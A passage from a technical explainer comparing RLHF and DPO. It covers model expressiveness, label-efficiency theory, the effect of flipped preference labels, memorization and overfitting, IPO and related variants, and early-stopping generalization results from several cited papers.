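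If only the reward model has the limitation, the same conflict makes it score all three responses equally. Reinforcement learning then has no reward differences to optimize, so it returns the reference policy. DPO finds the best policy, which gives C a probability of about one in 44,000. A weak reward model can therefore make RLHF do worse than DPO even with unlimited clean labels.

If both models are inadequate but can express the same rewards, the two methods perform equally well. If one model can express every reward the other can and more, Shi and colleagues still find examples in which the method with the less expressive model performs better.

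In each case, the method that performs far better is also the only one that flipped labels harm. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, the fitted margin between a good response and C falls from 1 to 0.57. When the policy is inadequate, RLHF's share of C rises from one in 22,000 to about one in 300, while DPO's stays at one third. When the reward model is inadequate, DPO's share rises from one in 44,000 to about one in 600, while RLHF's stays at one third.

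Shi and colleagues tested the table's predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. A separate harmlessness model supplied the true rewards, and both methods sampled new responses during training. The researchers weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, RLHF did better with the weak policy and DPO did better with the weak reward model. When both models were weakened, RLHF did worse than DPO, which the researchers attribute to the reward model being too weak.

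It isn't obvious which cell of the table describes a real project. Shi and colleagues argue that when the policy and the reward model are the same size, the policy is more likely to be inadequate, because its target is more complicated. But Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for a policy of 175 billion, and at that size the reward model might be the inadequate one.

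### What a policy has to learn about each token

A language model's policy is a set of probabilities for the next token. In the ideal policy, the probability of token $y_t$ after the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ is

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{\,q^*(y_t)/\beta}$$

For the last token of a response, the value $q^*$ is the true reward of the whole response. For any earlier token it is

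$$q^*(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,q^*(s)/\beta}\big]$$

where $s$ is the next token. This is an average over the continuations that the reference policy might write, with extra weight on the good ones.

Suppose each answer to the egg question has two tokens, "About" or "Exactly" followed by "six" or "twelve". Annotators care only about the number, so the reward is 2.0 for six and 0.5 for twelve, whatever the first word is. The reference policy continues with "six" 90 percent of the time after "About" and 50 percent of the time after "Exactly". With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives "About" a value of 1.92 and "Exactly" 1.51. The ideal policy therefore has to make "About" more likely relative to "Exactly" than the reference policy does, although no annotator prefers either word.

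The values of both tokens still add up to the right reward. "About six" gets 1.92 from its first token and 0.08 from its second, and "Exactly six" gets 1.51 and 0.49, so both total 2.0. (The implicit rewards are lower by the same constant for all four answers.) A policy has to split the reward correctly between the tokens, because its probabilities must add up to one at every step. A reward model doesn't have to do this, because it outputs one number for the finished answer and only has to learn that six is better than twelve.

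The correct split depends on what the reference policy tends to write next, which is unrelated to human preferences. DPO starts from the reference policy, so the network already contains this information in some form. But training still has to change the probability of each early token by the right amount, and preference labels provide only indirect information about that amount.

### A task in which the reward model needs fewer labels

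Shi and colleagues prove that learning the more complicated target can require more labels, using an artificial task with two-token responses. Each token has a vector of $d$ features. The true reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only $k$ of the first token's features, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$, and on one feature of the second token.

The second token's feature, however, contains a mixture of the first token's features. A reward model adds up the contributions of both tokens, so the mixture enters its score directly. A policy chooses the second token after the first is already fixed, and anything that depends only on the first token is then the same for every candidate and cancels out. The policy has to put the mixture into its weights for the first token instead:

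$$w_{\text{reward}} = w_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad\qquad w_{\text{policy}} = w_{\text{sparse}} + w_{\text{dense}}$$

The reward model has $k$ nonzero weights to find, while the policy may have $d$. Both learners receive the correct weights for the second token in advance, so they differ only in the first token. The paper measures error as the average squared difference between the true margin and the learned one over the $n$ training pairs, and finds

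$$\text{reward model: at most about } \frac{k\log d}{n}, \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: at least about } \frac{d}{n}$$

With $d = 1000$ and $k = 10$, the numerators are 69 and 1,000. If we ignore the constants, DPO needs about 14 times as many labels to reach the same error.

That factor depends on a set-up that strongly favors the reward model, whose estimator is limited to at most $k$ nonzero weights. Finding the best 10 of 1,000 features by exhaustive search would mean comparing about $2.6\times10^{23}$ combinations. A practical alternative penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, but Shi and colleagues guarantee only an error of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ for it. The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, which is about a million labels here. With that many labels, DPO's error is about 0.001 and the guarantee for the practical reward estimator is 0.008.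 The practical estimator may do better than its guarantee, but the advantage over DPO is proven only for the impractical one, and ordinary reward model training uses neither.

The lower bound for DPO treats all the policy's first-token weights as unknown. In principle, a learner could calculate the dense part of these weights from the reference policy and the features, subtract it, and search for the sparse remainder as the reward model does. Plain DPO doesn't do this, which suggests that its statistical disadvantage comes partly from the algorithm and not only from the lack of a reward model.

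The advantage also shrinks if real rewards are less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2025), who found that a fine-tuned reward model with frozen features could work well with 4.2 to 7.5 percent of its weights. For $d = 1000$, that means 42 to 75 features, which raises $k\log d$ to between 290 and 518. DPO would then need about 2 to 3.5 times as many labels as the reward model, rather than 14 times.

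The proven gap in the final policy's quality is even narrower. With $d = 1000$, $k = 10$ and 10 million labels, RLHF's suboptimality is at most about 0.083 and DPO's is at least about 0.1, again ignoring constants. Above roughly 14 million labels, the bounds overlap and no longer show that RLHF is better.

The proof covers only two tokens. Shi and colleagues say it does not extend directly to three or more, although they expect the same mechanism in longer responses. They also note that the difference disappears if both models are linear in the same features of the whole response, which is the setting where Zhou and colleagues found the same error in the weights for both methods. The reward model's advantage therefore depends on the policy having to work token by token.

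### Model size and the choice of β

Even without sparsity, a reward may depend on fewer features than the policy does. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study this case with a reward that is linear in $d_R$ features and a log-linear policy with $d_P$ features. Leaving out constants, coverage and a term for the effect of the KL penalty, they find

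$$\text{RLHF gap} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad\qquad \text{DPO gap} \approx \frac{d_P}{\beta\, n}$$

where the gap is again the suboptimality gap. With equal numbers of features, RLHF does better when labels are scarce and DPO does better when they are plentiful. For 1,000 features and $\beta = 0.1$, the two are equal at 100,000 labels, where both gaps are 0.1.

Nika and colleagues do not consider flipped labels, but the reduction in effective labels from the ideal case gives a rough estimate of their effect. If a flip rate of 20 percent makes 100,000 labels as informative as about 36,000 clean ones, the RLHF gap rises from 0.1 to 0.17 and the DPO gap from 0.1 to 0.28. DPO seems more sensitive to noise, since at flip rate $\eta$ its gap grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, compared with $1/(1-2\eta)$ for RLHF.

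Most of this apparent difference in sensitivity comes from holding $\beta$ fixed. According to Nika and colleagues, the best $\beta$ for DPO is proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, so it should be higher when labels carry less information. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.17 reduces the DPO gap to 0.17, the same as for RLHF. When margins are small, plain DPO makes this adjustment automatically, because label flips then act like a larger $\beta$. However, a larger $\beta$ also increases the KL term, which the formulas leave out.

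With $\beta$ tuned, the two formulas differ only in the number of features. If the policy needs four times as many features as the reward, DPO's gap is twice as large at every flip rate. Nika and colleagues expect the difference in the number of features to be greatest when a policy makes a sequence of decisions, as a language model does.

They also suggest that RLHF has the smaller gap whenever there are fewer labels than features, which they consider normal for language models. This conclusion is less certain because their formula for DPO holds only when $n$ is large enough.

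Nika and colleagues find that if the reward model cannot express the true reward, RLHF's bound gains a constant that remains however much data is used. DPO can make its corresponding term vanish by lowering $\beta$ as the data grow, provided that its policy class contains the best policy. This agrees with the table of Shi and colleagues. However, lowering $\beta$ conflicts with the need for a higher $\beta$ when labels are noisy.

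### Do trained reward models learn more easily?

Swamy and colleagues connect the simpler target to the idea in computer science that checking a solution, as a reward model does, is often easier than finding one, as a policy must. They acknowledge that one obstacle to applying this idea to language models is that developers usually build both models from the same network. The set of possible reward models is then as large as the set of possible policies, and standard learning theory predicts that both need the same number of labels.

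Swamy and colleagues assume that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. Reward modeling would then tend to find a simple reward, and reinforcement learning would only have to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies. They prove that, under conditions similar to those of their first theorem, DPO would match RLHF if it could be restricted to the same small set of policies, but the only way they know to impose that restriction is to train a reward model first.

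In one experiment, researchers trained three kinds of reward model on the same summarization comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint of Pythia, a family of small open language models. The three were an explicit reward model, an implicit one that leaves out the reference policy, and DPO's ordinary implicit reward, which includes it. The explicit model ranked held-out pairs most accurately. Making the reward a sum over token probabilities lowered the accuracy, and including the reference policy lowered it further. Comparing only DPO with an explicit reward model would not separate these two effects, because both changes happen at once.

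Swamy and colleagues then had each model choose the best of several sampled summaries. As the number of samples grew, the ranking of the three models matched their ranking on held-out pairs. In another test, explicit reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size. This would be expected if good summaries are easy to recognize, but summarization may be unusual in this respect. Recognizing a correct mathematical proof, for instance, may take a much more capable model.

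Other researchers have found the same weakness in implicit rewards. Lin and colleagues (2024), cited by Swamy and colleagues, observed that DPO's implicit reward generalizes less well than an explicit reward model to responses unlike the training data. DPO also learned the reward less well in experiments by Razin and colleagues on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, cited by Shi and colleagues.

Another possible explanation for why explicit reward models generalize better is that they compute rewards differently from implicit ones. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, in which "six minutes" and "360 seconds" may be similar. An implicit reward is a sum over the probabilities of particular tokens, so training can raise it for "six minutes" by making those exact words more likely, without raising it as much for "360 seconds".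 In this case the explicit model would generalize better even if the best policy were no more complicated than the reward. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues look for the cause in learning dynamics, meaning how the models change during training. Swamy and colleagues themselves doubt that explicit reward models generalize well in any absolute sense, since policies so often over-optimize against them.

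Shi and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the question of limited labels. They trained GPT-2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They compared an explicit reward model, trained with a new output layer, with the implicit reward learned through DPO. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model outperformed the implicit one on both kinds of label.

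This supports the claim that DPO needs more labels, but it does not test the sparsity explanation, since neither model had a sparse estimator. Both versions also used the same learning rate, and Shi and colleagues say they did not tune their settings extensively. They generally trained for three epochs, but trained the reward model for six on the 9,000 safety pairs to raise its training accuracy. A setting that suits an output layer trained from scratch may not suit DPO, and a poor setting could do more harm when the dataset is small. Most importantly, the researchers did not flip any labels to add noise.

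### From fewer labels to flipped labels

To apply the results for scarce labels to noisy ones, we have to infer that a dataset with some labels flipped behaves like a smaller clean one. The next table does this for the two-token task with 100,000 pairs, 1,000 features and 10 nonzero reward weights. It uses the error formulas without their constants, even where there is too little data for the proof to apply.

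| Flip rate | Equivalent clean labels | Error of reward model | Error of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 0.0007 | 0.010 |
| 20% | 36,000 | 0.0019 | 0.028 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 0.017 | 0.25 |

A flip rate of 20 percent multiplies both methods' errors by 2.8 compared with clean labels, because flips remove the same share of each method's information. DPO's harder target does not change this factor here. In absolute terms, DPO's error rises by 0.018 and the reward model's by only 0.0012, so DPO's increase is about 14 times as large. DPO has less information relative to what it must learn, so its error is already larger with clean labels.

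If the inference is right, a method's sensitivity to noise depends on how much it still gains from additional data. If a reward model's clean accuracy rises by three points between 36,000 and 100,000 clean pairs, and DPO's rises by six, then flipping 20 percent of 100,000 labels should lower their accuracy by three and six points respectively. If both stop improving well before 36,000 pairs, neither should lose much. DPO should therefore be more sensitive to noise than the reward model on small datasets, with little or no difference on large ones.

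However, this inference leaves out the distortion of the margins. At a flip rate of 20 percent, an ideal margin of 2.20 falls to 1.05 whatever the size of the dataset. This alone produces a squared error of about 1.3, almost 50 times DPO's error of 0.028 in the table. With an uncorrected loss, the same distortion affects both methods, so the reward model's easier target hardly matters for the size of the margins. The easier target still matters for ranking responses, since the distortion leaves the ranking mostly intact, and for corrected losses such as rDPO.

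Extending the GPT-2 experiment could directly test whether flipped labels act only by reducing the amount of information. At a flip rate of one third, $(1-2\eta)^2$ is one ninth, so 9,000 noisy pairs should be worth about 1,000 clean ones. If flipped labels have no other effect, the reward model's lead over DPO should be about the same on both datasets. Shi and colleagues have already measured the lead on 1,000 clean pairs, so the test would need only one more set of training runs, on the noisy pairs.

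The prediction is likely to fail because the calculation assumes that training averages over the labels, as it does when a model has far fewer adjustable weights than there are pairs. GPT-2-large has 774 million parameters and can memorize individual labels. In the clean experiment, every model fitted at least 85 percent of its training labels. If a third of the labels were wrong, a model that ranked every pair correctly would fit only 67 percent of them. To fit 85 percent, a model would have to reproduce more than half of the wrong labels, whereas a model trained on 1,000 clean pairs has no wrong labels to reproduce.

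## How wrong labels are memorized and what limits it

Whether a model averages over flipped labels or memorizes them one by one depends on how long it trains and how easily it can tell similar pairs apart. Reward models and DPO have the same loss, so in theory they run the same risk of memorizing wrong labels. In practice, developers train them differently, and some researchers think this gives two-stage RLHF a hidden advantage.

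### How hard a flipped label pulls

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, so a label's pull is $\sigma(-\Delta)$. The same weight appears when training updates the network:

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = \sigma(-\Delta)\,\nabla\big[r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\nabla\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

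The extra factor $\beta$ in DPO is the same for every pair, so it does not change which labels dominate.

The pull is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.95 at a margin of −3, so training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks against their label. This helps when the label is right, because the model has made a mistake. But once a model has learned from mostly correct labels that six minutes beats twelve, many of the pairs it ranks against their label have flipped labels. Liang and colleagues warn that DPO's weighting may amplify this noise, and Wang and colleagues make the same point about both methods.

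The heavier weight also helps by keeping the margin finite when the model cannot tell pairs apart. Suppose a dataset contains 100 such pairs, 20 of them with flipped labels, so the model has to give all 100 the same margin $\Delta$ in favor of the better response. The 80 correct labels push the margin up with a total weight of $80\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, and the 20 wrong ones push it down with $20\,\sigma(\Delta)$. These balance when $e^{\Delta} = 80/20$, which gives $\Delta = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Each correct label then has a weight of 0.2 and each wrong one a weight of 0.8, for a total of 16 on each side.

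The margin stops growing at the value that matches the 80-to-20 split because contradicted labels get extra weight. If every label had the same weight at every margin, the 80 would always outweigh the 20 and the margin would grow forever.

### When the model can tell the pairs apart

Real pairs usually differ in details that a large network can use to give each pair its own margin. For example, one prompt about boiled eggs mentions a camping stove, and another mentions a fear of salmonella. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so no second label counteracts a wrong one. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state in a lemma in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the margin with the lowest loss is the logarithm of the preference odds, which is infinite when all the labels for a pair agree. If a pair's only label is wrong, the model can therefore keep lowering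 the loss by becoming more certain of the wrong answer.

A toy model shows the order in which this happens. Let each pair's margin be the sum of a term shared by all 100 pairs and a private term that affects only that pair. Both terms start at zero and have the same learning rate. Each label starts with a pull of 0.5, so the 80 correct labels and 20 wrong ones exert a net pull of $40-10=30$ on the shared term, while each private term gets a pull of only 0.5. At first, the model therefore learns the general rule about 60 times as fast as it learns any individual label.

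The shared term grows more slowly as it approaches 1.39, where the opposing effects of correct and wrong labels on it balance. The private terms keep growing, at a rate of about 0.2 for a correctly labeled pair and 0.8 for a flipped one, so at this stage the model memorizes wrong labels about four times as fast as correct ones. Once the model has fitted the wrong labels individually, they no longer hold back the shared term, which then grows past 1.39.

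But margins grow more and more slowly. If one unit of training time is the time a pull of 1 takes to move a margin by 1, an unopposed margin takes 22 units to grow from 0 to 3 and another 386 to reach 6. A flipped pair that starts at −3 takes only four units to reach zero. Stopping early can therefore preserve the general rule and prevent much of the memorization.

In the toy model, memorizing a wrong label makes the model wrong only on that pair. Real networks reuse features across pairs, so a model that has learned to prefer twelve minutes on a camping stove may also give bad advice about other meals cooked on a camping stove.

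Developers could try to remove flipped pairs before the model memorizes them by discarding the pairs with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues explain why this is difficult with DPO's loss. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer the better response and 30 percent of labels are flipped. The ideal model then gives the better response a probability of 0.54, so a correct label has a loss of $-\log 0.54$ and a flipped one $-\log 0.46$. An error of only four percentage points in the model's probabilities can make the two losses equal, and a model halfway through training is unlikely to be more accurate than that.

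Their own method, ROPO, filters pairs and also changes the weight. The new weight is largest when the model slightly contradicts the label, and it falls to $4\alpha/(1+\alpha)^2$ of its maximum when the contradiction is strong, where $\alpha$ is a setting of at least 1. With $\alpha=10$, a strongly contradicted label keeps about a third of the maximum weight. The lower weight slows memorization of wrong labels but doesn't prevent it, and it slows the correction of the model's own mistakes just as much.

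### The argument that an underfitted reward model protects the policy

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that infinite margins are a bigger problem for DPO than for two-stage RLHF. Under the ideal policy, the odds of one response against another are the reference policy's odds times $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward margin between them. If every label for a pair favors the six-minute answer, $\Delta$ is infinite and the twelve-minute answer gets a probability of zero. Raising $\beta$ normally strengthens the penalty for leaving the reference policy, but here it has no effect because $\Delta/\beta$ remains infinite.

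One-sided labels are common even when opinion is divided. If 80 percent of annotators prefer six minutes and three annotators chosen at random label the pair, all three agree 52 percent of the time. With one annotator per pair, the labels are always one-sided.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models in practice underfit, so their margins never reach these infinite values. Dividing a finite margin by $\beta$ gives a finite shift, so the KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so by this account it lacks a form of regularization that RLHF had by accident.

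This argument has been influential. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats that removing the learned reward removes an important source of regularization, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes DPO's over-optimization to an unbounded implicit reward that can overwhelm the KL term. But the loss doesn't bound an explicit reward either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say that both methods can overfit in principle, and that early stopping can limit the problem in DPO.

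The theorems that show the two methods are equivalent don't refute the argument either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof assumes that the loss has a minimum, which excludes infinite rewards. When labels are one-sided, the loss has no minimum, so the result depends on when training stops.

Their experiments are very small. One has three responses, A, B and C, no prompt, and one adjustable number per response. Its three labels rank A above B, B above C, and A above C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gives A all the probability at every value of $\beta$ they tried. This confirms what the loss does when training runs that long, but the experiment includes no reward model, so it cannot show that one would have done better.

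The experiment includes no wrong labels either, but we can work out what one would do. Flipping the label for A and B changes the order to B, A, C, and DPO gives all the probability to B. Flipping the label for B and C leaves A on top. Flipping the label for A and C creates a cycle in which each response wins once, so the three scores tie and the policy stays at the reference. A wrong label is thus most harmful when it is consistent with the others, because then no contradiction limits the margin.

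### IPO and its fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. They show that under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO both maximize the average log-odds of being preferred, minus the KL penalty. On the log-odds scale, raising a response's chance of being preferred from 98 to 99 percent counts about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 percent. IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability itself. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the gain from moving away from the reference policy is limited and the KL penalty always has some effect.

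In practice, IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(\Delta-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

Every label has the same target, an implicit margin of one half, and the loss rises if the margin exceeds that target. A fully fitted label changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, at $\beta=0.1$, but by a factor of only 1.65 at $\beta=1$.

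In the example with three responses, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, IPO gives A 45 percent of the probability, B 32 percent and C 23 percent. If the label for A and B is flipped, they swap shares. The policy then wrongly produces B more often than A, but it still produces A about a third of the time, whereas DPO would stop producing it.

IPO limits how much damage each wrong label can do, but it doesn't prevent the model from memorizing wrong labels. If the model can distinguish the pairs, it fits each flipped label to the full target, just as it does each correct one. If it cannot distinguish them and 20 percent of labels are flipped, the shared margin settles at $0.8\times0.5-0.2\times0.5=0.3$. IPO also doesn't ignore labels that contradict the model. The gradient of its squared error with respect to the margin keeps growing with the contradiction, while DPO's never exceeds 1.

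The fixed target also limits what correct labels can do. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target has to be large enough to overturn the reference policy's ranking. At $\beta=0.1$, if the reference policy makes the worse response more than 148 times as likely as the better one, the worse response remains more likely even when the correct label is fitted perfectly. Likewise, a flipped label cannot overturn a correct ranking if the reference policy makes the better response more than 148 times as likely as the worse one. Such ratios are common for long responses because small differences in token probabilities multiply.

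*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not either probability itself. The policy can therefore still shift towards answers that no annotator has seen, as it can under DPO.

Other variants limit confidence only when there is evidence that annotators disagree. DPO-PRO, the method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, penalizes confident margins on pairs whose estimated preference is close to even. A single yes-or-no label per pair provides no such estimate, so the method reduces exactly to plain DPO. Developers can restore some of the penalty by treating each label as, say, 90 percent certain, as label smoothing does. With 10 percent smoothing, the loss for a single label is lowest at a margin of $\ln 9\approx2.2$ rather than at infinity,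 in both reward modeling and DPO.

### Reward models overfit too

Reward models do not naturally underfit, and longer training can make them overfit. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT, changing the learning rate by up to 50 percent made little difference, but training for several epochs (passes over the data) quickly led to overfitting, and the loss on held-out comparisons clearly got worse. They therefore trained for a single epoch.

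In one study, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives up to 36 comparisons per prompt, and each response can appear in up to eight of them. Shuffling all the comparisons into one dataset meant that the reward model trained on the same responses repeatedly, and it overfitted within a single epoch. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same batch prevented the overfitting and made the model much more accurate on held-out comparisons.

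So the restraint that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute to reward models came, at least in this prominent case, from training decisions that developers can also make for DPO. Comparing a reward model trained for one epoch with a DPO policy trained for three would mostly measure the effect of the extra epochs.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, shuffling the data differently each time. They then averaged the ten margins for each pair. The average was negative for about 25 percent of the training pairs, meaning that on average the models ranked those pairs opposite to the labels they had trained on, so they had not memorized all the labels.

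Many of the labels that the models had trouble fitting were probably wrong. Among held-out pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, but on only 16.4 percent of the 500 with the lowest. That gap is too large to be an accident, although GPT-4 makes mistakes and these pairs were not in the training data.

The same paper contains evidence against treating this as built-in protection. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained new reward models only on the pairs with the lowest margins, the models did worse than guessing on held-out pairs. They readily learned the wrong labels once no correct ones outweighed them. When the researchers trained on the tenth of the data with the highest margins, the training loss soon approached zero while the held-out loss rose, so a reward model can overfit a consistent dataset even if it underfits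 a mixed one. Softened labels, which have a finite ideal margin, kept the training loss away from zero and improved performance.

These results don't give an exact rate of memorization, since nobody knows which HH-RLHF labels are wrong. Researchers can measure that rate by flipping labels themselves and counting how many of the flipped training pairs the model ranks in the flipped order. They would need to subtract ordinary mistakes, because a model with a clean accuracy of 75 percent would match about 25 percent of the flipped labels without having memorized any.

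### What else holds each method back

Apart from epochs, learning rate and early stopping, which developers can choose freely in both methods, there are some differences in construction.

| | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A new output layer, so the first margins are arbitrary | The reference policy, so every margin starts at zero |
| Output | One number computed from the final hidden state | A sum of log-probability ratios over all tokens |
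| Size | Any size, such as 6 billion parameters for a 175-billion-parameter policy | The size of the policy |
| Role of $\beta$ | None in the reward model, but it limits the policy later | Sets how far the policy must move to reach a given margin |

Having only a single output does little to stop a reward model from memorizing wrong labels, because the network beneath that output is usually trained too, and its billions of weights can separate one pair from another. Memorization is much more limited if developers freeze that network and train only the output layer. With 4,096 weights, such a layer can fit random labels for only about 8,000 pairs.

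A smaller network may memorize less, but Ouyang and colleagues chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters because training was more stable and PPO needed less computation. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower held-out loss, the opposite of what one would expect if size mainly caused overfitting.

Early stopping works in both methods even if the held-out labels contain random flips. Memorizing training labels does not help the model predict which held-out labels are flipped, so the held-out loss rises when the model starts to memorize.

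Starting DPO from the reference policy limits memorization of wrong labels only if training is short. At the reference policy, every margin is zero, so flipped labels have the same weight in the gradient as correct ones. How long the weights stay nearly equal depends on $\beta$.

### How far the policy moves

To reach a margin of 1.39, DPO has to multiply the odds between the two responses by $e^{1.39/\beta}$, or $4^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 4 at $\beta=1$ and about a million ($4^{10}$) at $\beta=0.1$, though small changes per token are enough to produce a factor of a million.

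With a low $\beta$, a policy can change a great deal while its margins stay small. If DPO has multiplied the odds by 148 at $\beta=0.1$, the margin is only 0.5, and a correct label still has a pull of 0.38, compared with 0.62 for a flipped one. The extra weight on flipped labels hardly matters at this point, but the loss also does little to slow the policy down. With a high $\beta$, the margin grows and the pull of correct labels fades sooner. No value of $\beta$ stops the margin from growing if the labels are one-sided.

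The ideal RLHF policy would move exactly as far as DPO's. If the reward margin is 1.39 and $\beta$ is 0.1, its odds also change by a factor of about a million. The KL penalty is too small to prevent this. If the policy starts from an even split between two responses and becomes certain of the higher-reward one, the penalty is at most $0.1\times\ln2\approx0.07$, while the expected reward rises by 0.69. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, which makes the ideal factor $4^{50}$, about $10^{30}$.

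PPO will usually stop well before that, because it learns only from responses that the policy writes. Let $s$ be the probability of the better response, $\ell$ its log-odds, and $q=0.8$ the share of labels in its favor, and let the reference policy be evenly split. The forces that push $\ell$ upward are

$$\text{reward maximization: } s(1-s)\,(\Delta-\beta\ell), \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \beta\,\big(q-\sigma(\beta\ell)\big)$$

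With $\Delta=\ln4$ and $\beta=0.1$, both forces reach zero at the same point, odds of about a million to one. But the force in reward maximization includes the factor $s(1-s)$, which shrinks as the worse response becomes rare. At odds of 1,000 to 1, that force has fallen to 0.2 percent of its initial value, while DPO's is still at 45 percent. DPO keeps increasing the odds against the worse response because that response is in the dataset, even if the policy would almost never generate it.

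The length of training adds to this. Ouyang and colleagues sampled 256,000 responses for about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt, so a response with a probability of one in 1,000 would rarely appear among the samples for its prompt. They also set PPO's clipping limit to 0.2, so once an update has raised the probability of a token in a good response by 20 percent, raising it further in that update doesn't improve the objective.

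This argument from the formulas and settings explains why a policy trained with PPO might stay closer to the reference than one trained with DPO, but it doesn't measure where PPO stops. PPO also slows down for correct and incorrect preferences alike, so stopping sooner preserves variety and limits drift but cannot correct a ranking that the reward model has got wrong. If the reward model has memorized that twelve minutes is better, a policy that stops at 1,000 to 1 in favor of twelve is no more useful to someone boiling an egg than one that continues to a million to 1.

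### How well DPO generalizes from noisy labels

Theories about infinite margins describe training that continues until the loss is almost zero, but developers normally stop long before that. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyze these shorter runs for DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method that stops training on a pair once its margin reaches 1.

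They study prompts that fall into two groups, each with its own correct one-token answer. The network turns a prompt into a vector of $d$ numbers, and the vectors in each group cluster around a mean direction. A quantity $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. Training lasts for a limited number of steps, so the loss remains within a constant factor of its starting value. Under these conditions, and if the two mean directions are far enough apart, Im and Li prove that the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is, with high probability, at most

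$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5\,(2+\gamma)}\right) \qquad\text{as long as}\qquad \eta \;\le\; \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of labeled pairs and $c$ is a constant. The flip rate does not appear in the bound on errors, only in the condition. Until $\eta$ reaches the threshold, flipped labels do not weaken the guarantee at all.

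Early in training, all labels influence the model's updates nearly equally, and training has not run long enough for the model to learn individual labels. The model in effect averages the vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its label. Flipped labels make this average shorter but leave its direction almost unchanged, and only the direction affects the ranking.

The strength of this guarantee depends on how tight the clusters are. With $d=512$ and $\gamma=1$, the exponential is about $10^{-15}$. With $\gamma=1/8$ it is 0.47, hardly better than guessing. Loose clusters also lower the threshold for $\eta$, and the number of pairs needed to withstand a given flip rate grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\eta)^2\big)$, up to logarithmic factors. The factor $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ is the usual increase in sample size due to random flips.

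Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements that express a particular attitude or its opposite, raising the flip rate from 0 to 50 percent in steps of five points. They fine-tuned the whole network and averaged ten runs. The distance between the network's vectors for the two opposing groups of statements was 18.3 when the attitude was willingness to make acausal trades, but only 5.1 when it was a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on the acausal trade statements stayed high up to a larger flip rate, while accuracy on the safety statements soon began to fall almost in a straight line. They describe these trends for all three losses, which suggests that in short training it matters less that DPO's margin is unbounded than how clearly the network separates the answers.

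Robustness also depended on the model. An instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model separated both sets best and was the most robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them least and was the least robust. Larger models have more capacity to memorize, so they should have been less robust if memorization had been the main problem. Im and Li recommend measuring the separation before training and, if the separation is poor, using a loss designed for noise.

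These are favorable conditions for DPO. The theory covers one-token answers, but a real response may have hundreds of tokens. The experiments measure only accuracy, not the quality of the text the policy generates.

Im and Li did not train an explicit reward model, but nothing in their explanation suggests that one would behave differently. A reward model's output layer also draws a straight boundary through the network's vectors, and each label also has nearly the same influence on training while margins are small. If it does behave the same way, a reward model should rank new pairs about as well as a DPO policy when training stops early for both, provided that their networks separate good responses from bad ones equally clearly.

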